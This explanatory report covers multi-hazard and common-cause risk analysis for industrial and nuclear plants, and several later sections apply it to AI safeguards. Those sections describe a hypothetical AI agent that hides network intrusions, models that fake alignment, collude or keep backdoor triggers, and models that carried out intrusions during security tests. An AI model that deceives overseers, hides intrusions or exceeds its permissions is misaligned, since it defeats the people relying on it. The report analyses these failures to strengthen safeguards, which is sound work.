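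For each combination, analysts calculate the frequency and the consequences, including how far the heat, blast or poison would reach. They then combine the results into two measures. *Individual risk* is the yearly probability that a person at a given spot is killed, drawn as contour lines on a map. *Societal risk* is a curve that shows the frequency of accidents killing at least one person, at least ten, and so on. Krausmann and colleagues report that including earthquakes considerably raised the societal risk calculated for the storage tanks at an oil refinery.

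### A site with four vessels

*Multi-risk Approach to the QRA of Natech Scenarios* (Sorichetti, Misuri and colleagues, 2022) applied a similar procedure to an imaginary site in Italy. The site has two large floating-roof tanks, each holding about 7,400 tonnes of gasoline, and two pressurised vessels, each holding 45 tonnes of propane. It faces an earthquake with a peak ground acceleration of 0.5 g once in 500 years, a flood two metres deep once in 200 years, and five lightning strikes per square kilometre per year.

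In the flood calculation, the damage model gave the propane vessels a failure probability of 1, so the frequency of a release equals the frequency of the flood, 0.005 a year. The fires and explosions listed for these vessels have a combined frequency of about 0.0004 a year, which implies that about 8% of the releases ignite. The corresponding frequency for the earthquake is about a tenth as high, partly because the earthquake is rarer and partly because the vessels might survive it.

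The analysis began with ordinary industrial accidents, then added the natural hazards one at a time. *Potential life loss* is the expected number of deaths per year. A second index, the *expectation value*, gives more weight to accidents that kill many people.

| Accidents included | Potential life loss | Expectation value |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accidents only | 0.000285 | 0.135 |
| Plus lightning | 0.0627 | 3.07 |
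| Plus earthquake | 0.0692 | 3.53 |
| Plus flood | 0.117 | 7.33 |

With all three natural hazards included, the potential life loss is about 410 times as high as for ordinary accidents alone. It rises from one death in about 3,500 years to one in eight or nine years. The ratio reflects the low starting figure as much as the hazards. The calculation also makes the strong assumption that the propane vessels are certain to fail in a flood, and a lower failure probability would shrink the flood's share.

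The ranking of hazards is more useful, although it depends on the index. Lightning accounts for 54% of the increase in potential life loss and the flood for 41%. The order reverses for the expectation value, with 53% from the flood and 41% from lightning, because lightning mostly causes tank fires that kill few people, while the flood releases propane. The earthquake contributes only about 6% on either index. A manager would start with lightning protection if the priority were to reduce total deaths, or with the flood if it were to avoid a disaster with many deaths.

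Although the method covers several hazards, Sorichetti and colleagues calculate the risk from each separately and then add the results. The total would therefore omit the extra danger if an earthquake broke a river embankment and caused a flood, or left the propane vessels loose on their supports.

### The equation for an earthquake and a tsunami

Yamada, Nakajima and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a Risk Assessment Method*, the paper that lists the 20 combination events, also propose an equation for the two hazards together. In slightly simplified notation it is:

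core damage frequency = ∬ |dH(s)/ds| × T(t | s) × C(s, t) dt ds

Here *s* is the strength of the shaking at the plant and *t* is the height of the tsunami. The double integral adds up the product of the three terms over every combination of shaking strength and tsunami height.

The first term is the earthquake frequency. H(s) is the number of earthquakes per year that shake the plant more strongly than *s*. It falls as *s* rises, and how steeply it falls at a given *s* gives the frequency of earthquakes that shake the plant about that strongly.

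T(t | s) is the probability of each wave height given the shaking. It matters because the same earthquake causes both. If a plant faced 0.001 strong earthquakes and 0.0003 high tsunamis a year, an analyst who treated them as independent would expect a tsunami within a day after an earthquake only about once in 1.2 billion years, which is rare enough to drop from the analysis. But if a fifth of the earthquakes brought a tsunami, the plant would face both once in 5,000 years.

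This term is difficult to estimate. Most plants have separate studies of earthquakes and tsunamis, each with its own range of uncertainty. Yamada and colleagues suggest combining the two ranges in a joint probability distribution that allows for correlation, so that stronger shaking can go with higher waves. They note that a 2024 standard from the Atomic Energy Society of Japan assumes no correlation between the variability of the two hazards. Their method is approximate. Simulating the rupture of each fault would be more accurate but needs far more computing. The approximation can be less reliable when several earthquake sources contribute about equally to the danger.

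C(s, t) is the probability of core damage given both the shaking and the wave, so any weakening of the plant enters the calculation through this term. At Fukushima Daiichi the shaking buckled a water tank, and Higo and colleagues point out that a wave might then have disabled the tank or carried it off as debris.

Yamada and colleagues show how analysts could estimate such weakening, using hypothetical values for a seawater pump behind a protective wall. The pump typically withstands a 12-metre tsunami while the wall is intact, but only an 8-metre one if an earthquake has damaged the wall. The wall typically fails at an acceleration of 1,200 centimetres per second squared and the pump at 1,600, so some earthquakes would break the wall and leave the pump running but poorly protected.

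Yamada and colleagues simulate the earthquake and tsunami 100,000 times. In each trial, the computer draws a strength of shaking, which is the same for the wall and the pump, and checks whether either breaks. If the pump survives, the computer draws a tsunami height and compares it with what the pump can withstand, given the state of the wall. The share of trials in which the pump fails is its damage probability. Given how much they assume the waves and the pump's strength vary, a tsunami with a median height of 10 metres would disable the pump about 29% of the time behind an intact wall and about 75% of the time behind a damaged one.

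Another of their examples is an outdoor water tank, where both hazards damage the same part. An 18-metre tsunami would push the top of the tank sideways by 143 millimetres. Strong shaking beforehand would already have moved it by 79 millimetres, and the method assumes the two displacements add, for a total of 222 millimetres. In the combined case, the tank typically fails at 333 millimetres. The uncertainty in these figures comes from engineering judgement, and Yamada and colleagues call for more experiments and for tests of how much it affects the result. They demonstrate parts of the method but do not calculate a core damage frequency for any plant.

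### An illustrative calculation

A simple example with invented figures can show what the joint equation adds. It treats shaking as either "strong" or "not strong" and waves as either "high" or "not high". It also includes tsunamis from distant earthquakes that do not shake the plant, which Yamada and colleagues leave out.

Suppose strong earthquakes occur at a rate of 0.001 a year, and 20% of them cause a high tsunami. High tsunamis from elsewhere occur at a rate of 0.0001 a year. The probability of core damage is 0.01 if only the earthquake strikes, 0.05 if only the tsunami strikes, and 0.5 if both do.

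Two analysts working separately would each assume the plant was otherwise undamaged. The earthquake analyst multiplies 0.001 by 0.01 and gets 0.00001 a year. The tsunami analyst counts all high tsunamis, of which 0.0002 a year follow strong earthquakes and 0.0001 come from elsewhere, then multiplies the total of 0.0003 by 0.05 and gets 0.000015. The two results add up to 0.000025 a year, or once in 40,000 years.

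A joint analysis separates the cases:

| Case | Frequency per year | Probability of damage | Damage frequency per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong earthquake only | 0.0008 | 0.01 | 0.000008 |
| High tsunami only | 0.0001 | 0.05 | 0.000005 |
| Both | 0.0002 | 0.5 | 0.0001 |
| Total | | | 0.000113 |

The total risk is about once in 8,800 years, which is about 4.5 times the sum of the risks from the separate analyses. The combination accounts for less than a fifth of the hazardous events but nearly nine-tenths of the risk.

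This result is due to the earthquake weakening the plant rather than to the coincidence of the two hazards. If the earthquake does not make the plant more vulnerable to the wave, the plant survives both with a probability of 0.99 × 0.95, or 0.9405, so the probability of damage given both is 0.0595. Yamada and colleagues give an equivalent formula for equipment whose resistance to a tsunami does not depend on the earthquake.

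With 0.0595 in place of 0.5, the combination contributes 0.0000119 a year and the total is 0.0000249. This is slightly less than the sum of the two separate analyses, because that sum counts an accident twice when either hazard alone would have caused it. The excess damage frequency in this example therefore comes entirely from the weakened plant, not from co-occurrence itself.

The gap between the joint and separate results has a simple formula:

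excess = frequency of both × (probability of damage given both − sum of the two single probabilities)

In the example, the excess is 0.0002 × (0.5 − 0.06), or 0.000088 a year. Co-occurrence also matters, because weakening adds risk only if the second hazard arrives while the plant is weak. If strong earthquakes hardly ever brought tsunamis, the excess would be tiny however fragile the plant became.

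Without weakening, the separate sum is nearly right only because the tsunami analyst counted every high tsunami. If that analyst had left out those that follow earthquakes, expecting the earthquake analyst to deal with them, the sum would have been 0.000015. Damage frequency also leaves out how much harm an accident does, which two hazards can increase without making the accident more likely, for instance by closing the roads that residents need for evacuation.

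### Finding the break-even point

A manager can also use the example to work out when the combination is a greater concern than the two hazards on their own. The single-hazard cases contribute 0.000008 and 0.000005 a year, or 0.000013 together. The combination occurs 0.0002 times a year, so it contributes more than those two cases together if the probability of damage given both hazards exceeds 0.000013 ÷ 0.0002, or 0.065.

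This form is useful because the break-even point depends only on the relative frequencies of the cases. The example has two combinations and eight strong earthquakes without a tsunami for every high tsunami that strikes alone. If all three cases were ten times as frequent, or a tenth as frequent, the break-even point would still be 0.065. An analyst who does not know how often strong earthquakes occur can still compare the cases, provided the proportions are roughly right.

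The analyst also doesn't need a precise probability of damage given both hazards. Engineers might argue over whether it is 0.3 or 0.7, but both values are far above 0.065, so they can agree that the combination deserves more attention. In the example, reinforcing the pump's wall to reduce this probability from 0.5 to 0.1 would cut the total risk by 71%, while halving both single-hazard probabilities would cut it by only 6%.

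The break-even point depends on the share of strong earthquakes that bring a high tsunami. If the share were 50%, the break-even point would fall to 0.02, and at 5% it would be 0.29. At 1% it would be 1.49. Probabilities cannot exceed 1, so the combination could not dominate even if it always destroyed the plant. An analyst who is unsure of the share should calculate the break-even point for a range of values and see whether the decision changes.

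The break-even point cannot show whether the plant is safe enough. A regulator who requires core damage to be rarer than once in 100,000 years needs the absolute frequency, which the ratio does not provide.

### What disaster records show

If weakening is common, past disasters with two hazards should have caused more harm than two separate disasters would have. The main evidence comes from EM-DAT, an international database of disasters that killed at least ten people, affected at least 100, or led to an emergency declaration or a call for international help.

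*Reclassifying historical disasters* (2024) used the database's notes on associated hazards to sort 16,535 disasters from 1900 to 2023. About 19% involved more than one hazard, and these caused nearly 59% of the economic losses, but single-hazard disasters caused more deaths. The method misses some combinations because the database often splits a combined disaster into separate entries, as it did with the Pacaya eruption and Tropical Storm Agatha in Guatemala.

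To catch more of them, Jäger, de Ruiter and colleagues (2025), in *What can we learn about multi-hazard impacts from global disaster records?*, also compared places and dates. Using 5,868 records from 2000 to 2018, they linked two records from the same country if their areas overlapped by at least half and the hazards began within three months of each other. By this definition, 35% of events involved more than one hazard, and those events accounted for 69% of deaths, 78% of economic damage and 83% of people affected.

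These shares are less striking than they look, because an event with several hazards would cause more harm than an event with one even if no hazard made another worse. A fairer comparison is with the share of individual hazards that belonged to combined events, which was 61%. By that comparison, a hazard in a combined event was associated, on average, with about 1.4 times as many deaths and about 2.3 times as much damage as a hazard on its own.

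The result also depends heavily on how the records are grouped. Without linking separate records, Jäger and colleagues found that combined events accounted for 43% of hazards and 40% of people affected, so a hazard in a combined event affected slightly fewer people on average than one on its own. After linking, a hazard in a combined event affected about three times as many people as one on its own.

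Their closest test of weakening compared the average harm from a pair of hazards with the sum of the averages for each hazard alone. They required at least 50 cases for each average, which left eight comparisons.

| Pair | Economic damage | Deaths | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood and flood | Too few cases | More than the sum | More than the sum |
| Extreme wind and flood | No clear difference | No clear difference | Less than the sum |
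| Flood and landslide | Too few cases | Less than the sum | No clear difference |
| Earthquake and landslide | Too few cases | Too few cases | No clear difference |

Only pairs of floods did more harm than the two hazards would have done separately. This fits the idea of weakening, since an earlier flood can saturate the ground and leave people with fewer means to cope. The harm from wind and floods may simply add up because wind mostly damages roofs and outer walls, while water damages the lower floors. Where the total was smaller than the sum, the two hazards may have struck some of the same people, who are counted only once.

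No pair did significantly less harm than either of its hazards alone. The records therefore support planning for combinations, but not a general rule that hazards multiply each other's effects. An analyst who claims that one hazard would weaken a particular plant against another needs evidence from that plant, such as a wall that the first hazard would crack.

Even these modest findings are uncertain, because a few very large disasters dominate the averages. In all 16 sets of figures for pairs and single hazards, the average was higher than three-quarters of the individual cases. Jäger and colleagues counted a difference only when the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. This is a strict test, so there may be real effects even where they found "no clear difference".

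The records also have systematic errors. EM-DAT underreports heatwaves, and it lists damage for only 30% of the flood records in the sample. When Jäger and colleagues added up losses, they treated missing figures as zero, which makes the totals too low. They also found two successive earthquakes in Iceland with exactly the same reported damage, so the database may have counted one loss twice. Double counting would make a pair look worse than it was, and it could explain some of the flood result.

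The data are also weak on location. They usually assign a disaster to a whole province, so a flood in one valley can appear to overlap with a landslide far away. *Geo-Disasters* (2025) adds that the location data match places by name against a different list of regions from the one EM-DAT uses, so places with the same name can be confused.

The comparison cannot fully separate the effect of weakening from that of the hazards' strength. A strong earthquake kills more people than a mild one and also sets off more landslides, so earthquakes with landslides may be deadlier because they are stronger. A 2014 study by Budimir and colleagues, which Jäger and colleagues cite, allowed for some of these differences and still found more deaths when landslides accompanied an earthquake. But it lacked the data to test whether the two hazards caused more deaths together than they would have separately.

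EM-DAT also leaves out most combinations of hazards that did little harm, because they never met its threshold. It can help estimate how bad combined disasters are, but not how often a plant or town survives two hazards. That probability has to come from engineering, as in the simulations of the pump and wall.

### The same terms for a cyber-defence agent

Each term in the joint calculation has a counterpart in the case of the misaligned agent that hides intrusions while defending a military network. War corresponds to the earthquake, misalignment corresponds to the tsunami, and a long shutdown of the army's supply system can stand for core damage.

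| Term in the plant example | Counterpart in the AI case | How well anyone could know it |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of strong earthquakes | How often the state goes to war | Bounded roughly, from the history of similar states |
| Probability of a high tsunami given an earthquake | Probability that the agent in use during a war is misaligned | Judged |
| High tsunamis from elsewhere | Probability that the agent in use during peacetime is misaligned | Judged |
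| Damage from the earthquake alone | Enemy hackers cause a shutdown although the agent works as intended | Measured in exercises, if the mock attackers resemble real ones |
| Damage from the tsunami alone | The agent's misbehaviour leads to a shutdown in peacetime | Measured for a deliberately planted flaw, judged for real ones |
| Damage given both | The agent's misbehaviour leads to a shutdown in wartime | Measured for the same flaw under simulated wartime conditions, judged for real ones |

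The two probabilities of misalignment are the least reliable inputs. A clean test result does not rule out misalignment, we have no long record from which to estimate the probabilities, and they may change as systems become more capable.

The last two rows are more promising. Researchers could train an agent to hide intrusions and install it on a copy of the network. They could run it first with peacetime permissions and a full team of reviewers, then with wartime permissions and most of the reviewers busy elsewhere. The difference between the two runs would correspond to that between the pump's 12 metres behind an intact wall and its 8 metres behind a damaged one. Real misalignment could be subtler than the planted kind, so the result would be evidence about the safeguards, not an estimate of the overall risk.

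One adjustment is necessary because a tsunami is an event, whereas misalignment is a condition that can last for years. It therefore makes more sense to ask how much time a misaligned agent spends in peace and in war than how often misalignment occurs. This makes part of the break-even calculation easier. Suppose a state is at war for one year in ten and its agent is equally likely to be misaligned in war and in peace. A misaligned agent would then spend nine years at peace for each year at war. Wartime would account for more of the expected shutdowns if a year of war were more than nine times as likely as a year of peace to bring a shutdown.

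The probability of misalignment cancels out of that comparison because it multiplies both sides equally. If pressure to deploy agents quickly made misalignment more common in wartime, the break-even ratio would be lower than nine. The probability does not cancel out of the comparison with war alone, because enemy hackers could cause a shutdown whatever the agent's aims. An army could therefore use the method to decide whether to assign its next reviewer to peacetime audits or to a wartime reserve, but not to decide whether the total risk from the agent is tolerable, since that depends on how likely misalignment is.

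## Checking whether safeguards fail together

Plants usually test their safeguards on ordinary days. If a sprinkler system fails to start in one test out of 100, an analyst can reasonably use a failure rate of 1% for a fire that a careless welder starts. That figure is far too low for a fire that starts when an earthquake breaks a tank, because the earthquake may also have snapped the sprinkler pipes. For that fire, the analyst needs the sprinklers' failure rate after an earthquake, which ordinary tests do not measure.

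The error grows when analysts multiply the failure rates of several safeguards as if the safeguards failed independently. It can be very large, as at Fukushima Daiichi, where a single tsunami flooded several backup generators.

### What 38 experts expected

Hardly any data exist on how safeguards perform during natural hazards, so Misuri, Landucci and Cozzani surveyed experts for *Assessment of safety barrier performance in Natech scenarios*. The anonymous online survey covered 16 safeguards used at chemical plants. Nine were *active*, meaning that something has to switch them on, such as sprinklers and gas detectors. Seven were *passive*, such as fire walls and the basins around tanks that catch spills. Forty-one people from universities, industry, consultancies and regulators answered, and the team excluded three who had no experience with such equipment.

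For each safeguard, the experts said whether a flood or an earthquake could disable it, then chose one of seven verbal ratings for how likely this was. The team converted the ratings into numbers, from 0 for "impossible" to 1 for "certain", and took the median. The conversion is a weak point, because "uncertain" became 0.25. An expert who chose it to mean "I can't tell" would have been counted as thinking failure fairly unlikely.

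| Safeguard | Type | Flood | Earthquake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprinklers, water curtains and deluge systems | Active | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| Systems that fill tanks with inert gas to prevent fire | Active | About 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Basins that catch spills | Passive | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Average of the nine active safeguards | | 0.38 | 0.5 |
| Average of the seven passive safeguards | | 0.27 | 0.38 |

Active safeguards did worse on average under both hazards, probably because they need pumps, pipes, sensors and power. The catch basins were the main exception, since a basin already under water cannot hold a spill.

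Misuri and colleagues then adjust the ordinary failure rate. They assume that an active safeguard works only if it survives the hazard and does not fail for some everyday reason as well:

failure probability during the hazard = 1 − (1 − *φ*) × (1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the ordinary failure probability and *φ* is the experts' median. With a *φ* of 0.75, a sprinkler system that ordinarily fails 1% of the time would fail about 75% of the time in an earthquake, because 1 − 0.25 × 0.99 is 0.7525. Better maintenance would hardly help, since a perfectly maintained system would still fail 75% of the time. For passive safeguards, the method multiplies the normal effectiveness by 1 − *φ*.

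The survey did not specify how strong the flood or earthquake was, so its medians are only starting points for a particular site. The experts also disagreed widely about some equipment. For sprinklers in a flood, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.175 to 0.75, perhaps because the experts were picturing different plants. The survey did not cover procedures or emergency teams.

The survey's most important limit for studying joint failure is that the experts judged one safeguard at a time. If four safeguards each have a 50% chance of failing in a flood and fail independently, the plant loses all four in about 6% of floods. If all four depend on one pump house, the plant could lose them all in nearly half. The survey's medians would be the same in both cases.

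### A tank fire during a flood

Misuri, Landucci and Cozzani (2021) apply their adjustment to a full risk calculation for an imaginary tank farm in *Assessment of risk modification due to safety barrier performance degradation*. They assume that a flood two metres deep comes once in 500 years and has a 41% chance of breaking a gasoline tank. The gasoline then has a 90% chance of catching fire. This gives a fire about once in 1,350 years, which could spread to two other tanks and two pressurised vessels.

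The team analysed complex safeguards in more depth than simple ones. Relief valves sit on top of the tanks and need no power, so the team assumed that the flood would not affect them. For fireproofing, it used the survey's value of 0.15. For the foam and deluge systems, it drew *fault trees*, diagrams of the component failures that can stop a system, and marked the components that two metres of water would disable. Grid power would probably fail, and the backup generators and pumps would be under water, so both systems were certain to fail.

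How much flood damage to the safeguards raises the calculated risk depends on the index. The expectation value gives extra weight to accidents with many deaths. With ordinary failure rates, it was about 1.5 times its value if the fire never spread. With flood-damaged safeguards, it was more than six times that value, so the damage raised this index about fourfold. The expected number of deaths per year barely changed, because the deadliest outcomes are much rarer than the first fire. Misuri and colleagues conclude that the risk rises about tenfold, which is more than the increase in either index. On their maps of individual risk, flood damage also extends the area where the yearly chance of death exceeds 1 in 100,000 from a limited part of the tank farm to all of it.

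Assuming that the flood defeats every safeguard would repeat the "game over" error, because the safeguards that survived still mattered. Leaving every safeguard out of the calculation made the expectation value six or seven times higher again. In the paper, the fire has an almost 99% chance of spreading to at least one more tank or vessel, but only about a 14% chance of bursting a pressurised vessel.

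Misuri, Ricci and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Safety Barrier Degradation*, found that degradation raised the calculated risk of both the initial accident and its spread. Analysts may not need to study every safeguard this closely. In a case with five safeguards, *A framework of sensitivity analysis for the performance assessment of safety barriers* found that only two, one active and one passive, needed an accurate model of the damage from natural hazards.

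### The beta factor

Safeguards can also fail together when there is no disaster. Two generators may have the same faulty part, or a mechanic may make the same mistake on both. The *beta factor* is the share of a component's failures that affect all copies at once.

Suppose a plant has two generators and each fails to start 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. Now suppose beta, the fraction of each generator's failures that have a cause that stops both, is 0.1. Shared causes then stop both with probability 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001. Each generator's other failures have probability 0.009 and coincide with probability 0.009 × 0.009, or 0.000081. The total is about 0.00108, nearly 11 times the independent estimate, and shared causes account for more than nine-tenths of it.

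A third generator of the same kind would help little. If failures were independent, it would cut the probability of losing all the generators from 0.0001 to 0.000001. With a beta of 0.1, the probability falls only from 0.00108 to 0.00100, because the shared cause stops the third generator too. Keeping two generators and halving beta would cut it to about 0.00059.

Using a beta factor means assuming that a shared cause always stops every copy. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considers this simplification useful when data are scarce, but its plant models use *alpha factors*, which are the fractions of failure events that stop one copy, two copies and so on. If 95 of 100 failure events in groups of three pumps stopped one pump, three stopped two and two stopped all three, the alpha factors would be 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02.

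For US nuclear plants, such figures come from operating experience. Idaho National Laboratory's *CCF Parameter Estimates* takes them from reports of equipment failures, and its 2020 update used the most recent 15 years of data. Fifteen years of mostly ordinary operation provide plenty of evidence about faulty parts and careless maintenance, but very little about a flood expected at a site once in 1,000 years.

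Once such a flood has disabled both generators, the probability of losing both is 1, whatever beta was. Suppose that the plant loses grid power for ordinary reasons once in 20 years, and that a flood cuts the grid and disables both generators once in 1,000 years. Ordinary outages then lead to a blackout at a rate of 0.05 × 0.00108 a year, or once in about 18,500 years. Including the flood shortens the interval to about 950 years, so an analyst who relied on the beta factor alone would think blackouts nearly 20 times rarer than they are.

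The flood needs its own branch in the calculation, because raising beta to make up the difference would make the generators look unreliable in every ordinary outage. Misuri and colleagues did this for the tank farm. Their ordinary failure rate for the foam system already included a beta of 5%, and for the flood they treated the submerged parts as certain to fail.

### Separation, diversity and portable equipment

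Engineers try to remove whatever the copies of a safeguard have in common. A US standard that the NRC handbook cites lists four things to check: service conditions, environment, design or manufacturer, and maintenance.

*Separation* means placing the copies where one event cannot reach them all. The right kind of distance depends on the hazard. One flood can reach two generators a kilometre apart on the same flood plain, but placing one a few metres higher may be enough to separate them. The connections also need separation, including equipment such as the switchgear that flooded at Fukushima Daiichi.

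*Diversity* means using different designs for the same job, so that one defect cannot stop them all. The protection it gives is easy to overestimate. At the Sequoyah nuclear plant in Tennessee in 1998, packing failed on both motor-driven and turbine-driven feedwater pumps. The different drives did not protect the similar parts inside the pumps. The NRC found no comparable event in diverse pumps of this type between 2006 and 2020, and it advises analysts to treat the possibility as an uncertainty instead of modelling it. It also generally keeps emergency diesels and dissimilar backup diesels in separate groups, but acknowledges that this may understate the risk because the diesels probably share surroundings and maintenance practices.

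*Portable equipment* can help even when no one knows in advance which part will fail. A pump on a trailer can stay in a safe place until someone needs it. But people have to move it, perhaps over broken roads, and then connect it, and the fuel may run out in the meantime.

After Fukushima, the US nuclear industry built a programme called FLEX around portable equipment. In March 2012 regulators ordered every American plant to prepare for losing all AC power and normal cooling water at every reactor on its site. Under FLEX, staff first use installed equipment such as batteries and steam-driven pumps, then connect portable pumps and generators kept on site, and later receive more equipment from national depots in Memphis and Phoenix. Unlike most earlier preparations, FLEX starts from the loss of function, so nobody has to predict the cause.

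One criticism of FLEX is that the flood that disables a plant could also disable its portable equipment. After Fukushima, plants recalculated their flood and earthquake hazards, and many found them worse than the original designs had assumed. In January 2019 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission voted three to two to drop a proposed rule that would have made plants protect FLEX equipment against the recalculated hazards. Commissioner Jeff Baran, who dissented, objected that plants could keep preparing for outdated hazards. The majority replied that the agency was already reviewing the new hazards plant by plant and could order changes where a site needed them.

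Baran is right about shared causes. A portable pump in a shed that floods along with the plant is no more useful than another generator in the basement. Individual reviews could protect as well as a general rule if each one covers the shed and the route from it to the reactor.

### Seven techniques for aligning AI

AI developers also rely on several safeguards at once. Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that the benefit depends on how independently the safeguards fail. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time and all ten must fail before anyone is harmed, the probability of harm is 1 in 10 billion when the failures are independent and 1 in 10 when they always happen together.

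In their paper, published in October 2025, Dung and Mai chose seven alignment techniques and seven conditions that might defeat them:

- developers are unwilling to accept the cost or lost performance of a safe system, which the paper calls a *safety tax*
- AI becomes extremely capable, or its abilities jump suddenly
- a model learns early in training to pretend that it is aligned
- AI systems collude with one another
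- someone, by accident or on purpose, creates the conditions for the emergent misalignment seen in the fine-tuning experiments
- judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it
- a model draws dangerous lessons from its alignment training.

For each pair, they reasoned from the literature about whether the condition could defeat the technique, then marked it as a weakness, not a weakness, or unclear.

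| Technique | How it is supposed to work | Weaknesses out of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favours those they like | 5 |
| AI feedback | Another AI does the rating, following written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | 6 |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue and a person picks the winner | 5, and 1 unclear |
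| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter patterns inside a model that correspond to traits such as honesty | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AI systems, then trains a stronger one on the results | 2 |
| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | 1, and 2 unclear |

The overlap is greatest among the cheap techniques that fit current training methods. AI feedback and weak-to-strong training have the same six weaknesses, and human feedback has five of those six. A developer who used all three would still be vulnerable under five of the seven conditions, much as identical generators share the same weaknesses.

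Debate and representation engineering make a better pair. The only weakness they share is the risk that a model draws dangerous lessons from its training, and that risk threatens every technique in the table except Scientist AI. Dung and Mai therefore recommend research into combining the two, although nobody has yet shown that debate works in practice on a leading model. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have few weaknesses, but both have a high safety tax, so a company racing its competitors is unlikely to adopt them.

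Some experimental evidence suggests that safeguards of this kind can fail together. Dung and Mai cite a 2024 study in which Hubinger and colleagues tested models with a hidden trigger that made them misbehave. Human feedback, training on examples of good behaviour and training against hostile prompts did not remove the trigger, even in combination.

The table records the judgement of two people, who call it highly exploratory. It contains no probabilities, so a weakness shared by two safeguards doesn't show how strongly their failures are correlated. For instance, human feedback and debate might both fail once AI became capable enough, but if debate failed much later, it would still provide protection in the meantime. Slight and fatal weaknesses also get the same mark.

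Some of the table's marks conflict with the paper's text. In the table, iterated amplification resists both deception and collusion, but according to the text it may be prone to both, which would raise its weaknesses from two to four. The table marks Scientist AI "unclear" for very capable or fast-improving AI, but the text describes this as a weakness. The overlap among the three cheap techniques is the firmer finding because it doesn't depend on these entries.

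Dung and Mai also leave out monitoring, safety tests and governance, which limit the harm from a model whose alignment has failed. They expect these measures to be useful additions because the measures work so differently from training. That difference does not establish whether the measures are independent of one another.

### When two companies use the same contractor

Safety tests at different companies can fail for the same reason if they share a supplier. In 2026, models from Meta and Google carried out intrusions during tests involving Irregular, a contractor that tests the security of AI models. Because the two companies are competitors, an analyst looking for a common cause would naturally start with Irregular.

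The contractor's involvement in both cases does not establish that it caused either. Each company could have made its own mistake, or both models could have tended to go beyond their instructions. A contractor with many customers will also be involved in many incidents by chance. If one firm took part in 80% of the industry's security tests, two unrelated incidents would both involve it 64% of the time.

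To show a common cause, investigators would need to find the same fault in both tests and trace it to something the tests shared. The shared source might be a copied network setting that left a route to the internet open, or a mistaken instruction about which computers the model was allowed to attack. Investigators would also need to check whether other customers with the same fault had incidents and customers without it did not. Blaming the contractor too early could leave the real fault in place at both companies.

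The remedies from nuclear engineering apply even before anyone establishes the cause. A second contractor would add diversity only if it did not copy the first one's settings or rent the same computers. For separation, someone who did not build the test environment would confirm that it had no route out. The company could also give that person the means to cut the connection during a test.

### What war or misuse could weaken at once

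Many of the remaining AI safeguards depend on people and institutions, so a war could disrupt several at once, much as the Kocaeli earthquake deprived the same industrial sites of power, water and staff. Someone deliberately misusing AI could also bypass several safeguards at once, though usually on one system rather than across a whole country. The table separates evidence from inference.

| Safeguard | What a war could do | What a misuser could do | Basis |
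|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who monitor AI systems | Move them to more urgent work | Exhaust them with false alarms | Inference, with evidence of staff shortages in natural disasters |
| Outside review | Keep reviewers out for reasons of secrecy | Run a private copy that no reviewer can see | Inference for war; true by definition of a private copy |
| Communication between states | Close channels or destroy trust in them | Forge messages so that people doubt real ones | Inference |
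| Willingness to shut a system down | Make people fear losing a battle without it | Keep a harmful system running on purpose | Inference for war; true by definition of deliberate misuse |
| Alignment training | Leave less time for it before deployment | Undo it by retraining the model | Inference for war; experiments for misuse |

The entry on retraining has the best support. In Dung and Mai's table, emergent misalignment is a weakness of human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training and debate, so someone who deliberately created it could defeat four of the seven techniques with one act. The fine-tuning experiments produced the effect in models that already had standard safety training, but for debate it remains a prediction because no leading model has been trained that way.

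War is more likely to act through the safety tax, because of the deployment pressure Kempkey and colleagues describe. It would then count most heavily against Scientist AI and iterated amplification, the two techniques with the fewest other weaknesses. This is an inference from Dung and Mai's table.

A war also would not necessarily weaken every safeguard in the table. Governments at war hire more security staff and watch their networks more closely. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly their messages travelled. An analyst should therefore ask which safeguards would lose people, access or authority in a particular war, rather than apply one beta factor to all of them.

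Testers can partly measure whether safeguards fail together. Suppose two monitoring systems each miss 10 of 100 planted intrusions. If their misses were independent, about one of the 100 would get past both. If six get past both, the systems share a weakness, perhaps because their developers built both from the same model. Repeating the test under simulated wartime conditions would show whether the overlap grew. The test could not measure a government's willingness to shut a system down, because people who know they are in an exercise have nothing to lose by switching it off.

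Engineers sometimes design a safeguard to move to a safe position when it loses power or staff. The experts in Misuri and colleagues' survey thought that emergency shutdown valves would probably survive a flood, and the researchers attribute this to such fail-safe designs. Similarly, an army could make an AI agent's wider permissions expire every day unless two people renewed them. A staff shortage would then reduce the agent's permissions instead of leaving them unchecked.

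It is hard to decide which position is safe when a system fails. At Fukushima Daiichi, a circuit meant to protect against a burst pipe may have shut off Unit 1's cooling when the circuit lost power. If an AI agent defending a network lost its permissions during an attack, the attackers could benefit. The army would need to decide beforehand which permissions the agent could lose without leaving the network undefended, and train people to take over the rest.

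## Tracing how one failure causes the next

An accident that gets past its safeguards can damage equipment that the original hazard did not damage. When one technological accident causes another, engineers call it a *domino effect*. *Multi-hazard risk assessment in process industries* (He, Chen and Weng, 2021) gives the explosions at Tianjin in 2015 and Beirut in 2020 as typical examples. Both began with fires that nobody could control.

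### From one burning tank to the next

Analysts start with the first accident, such as a burning tank, and work out how much heat or blast would reach each neighbouring tank, and whether fragments could hit it. For each tank where the heat or blast would exceed a damage threshold, they estimate the probability of a second accident.

Heat is the main way that fires spread between tanks, according to *Improved pool fire initiated domino effect assessment in atmospheric tank farms*. Engineers measure it in kilowatts per square metre (kW/m²), and strong sunlight delivers about 1. One widely used threshold for tank fires is 15 kW/m², while the US National Fire Protection Association has suggested 30. For blast, some analysts use a cautious threshold of 7 kilopascals, about 7% of atmospheric pressure. This figure comes from *Escalation Thresholds in the Assessment of Domino Accidental Events* (Cozzani,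 Gubinelli and Salzano, 2006), which revised the thresholds for heat, blast and fragments.

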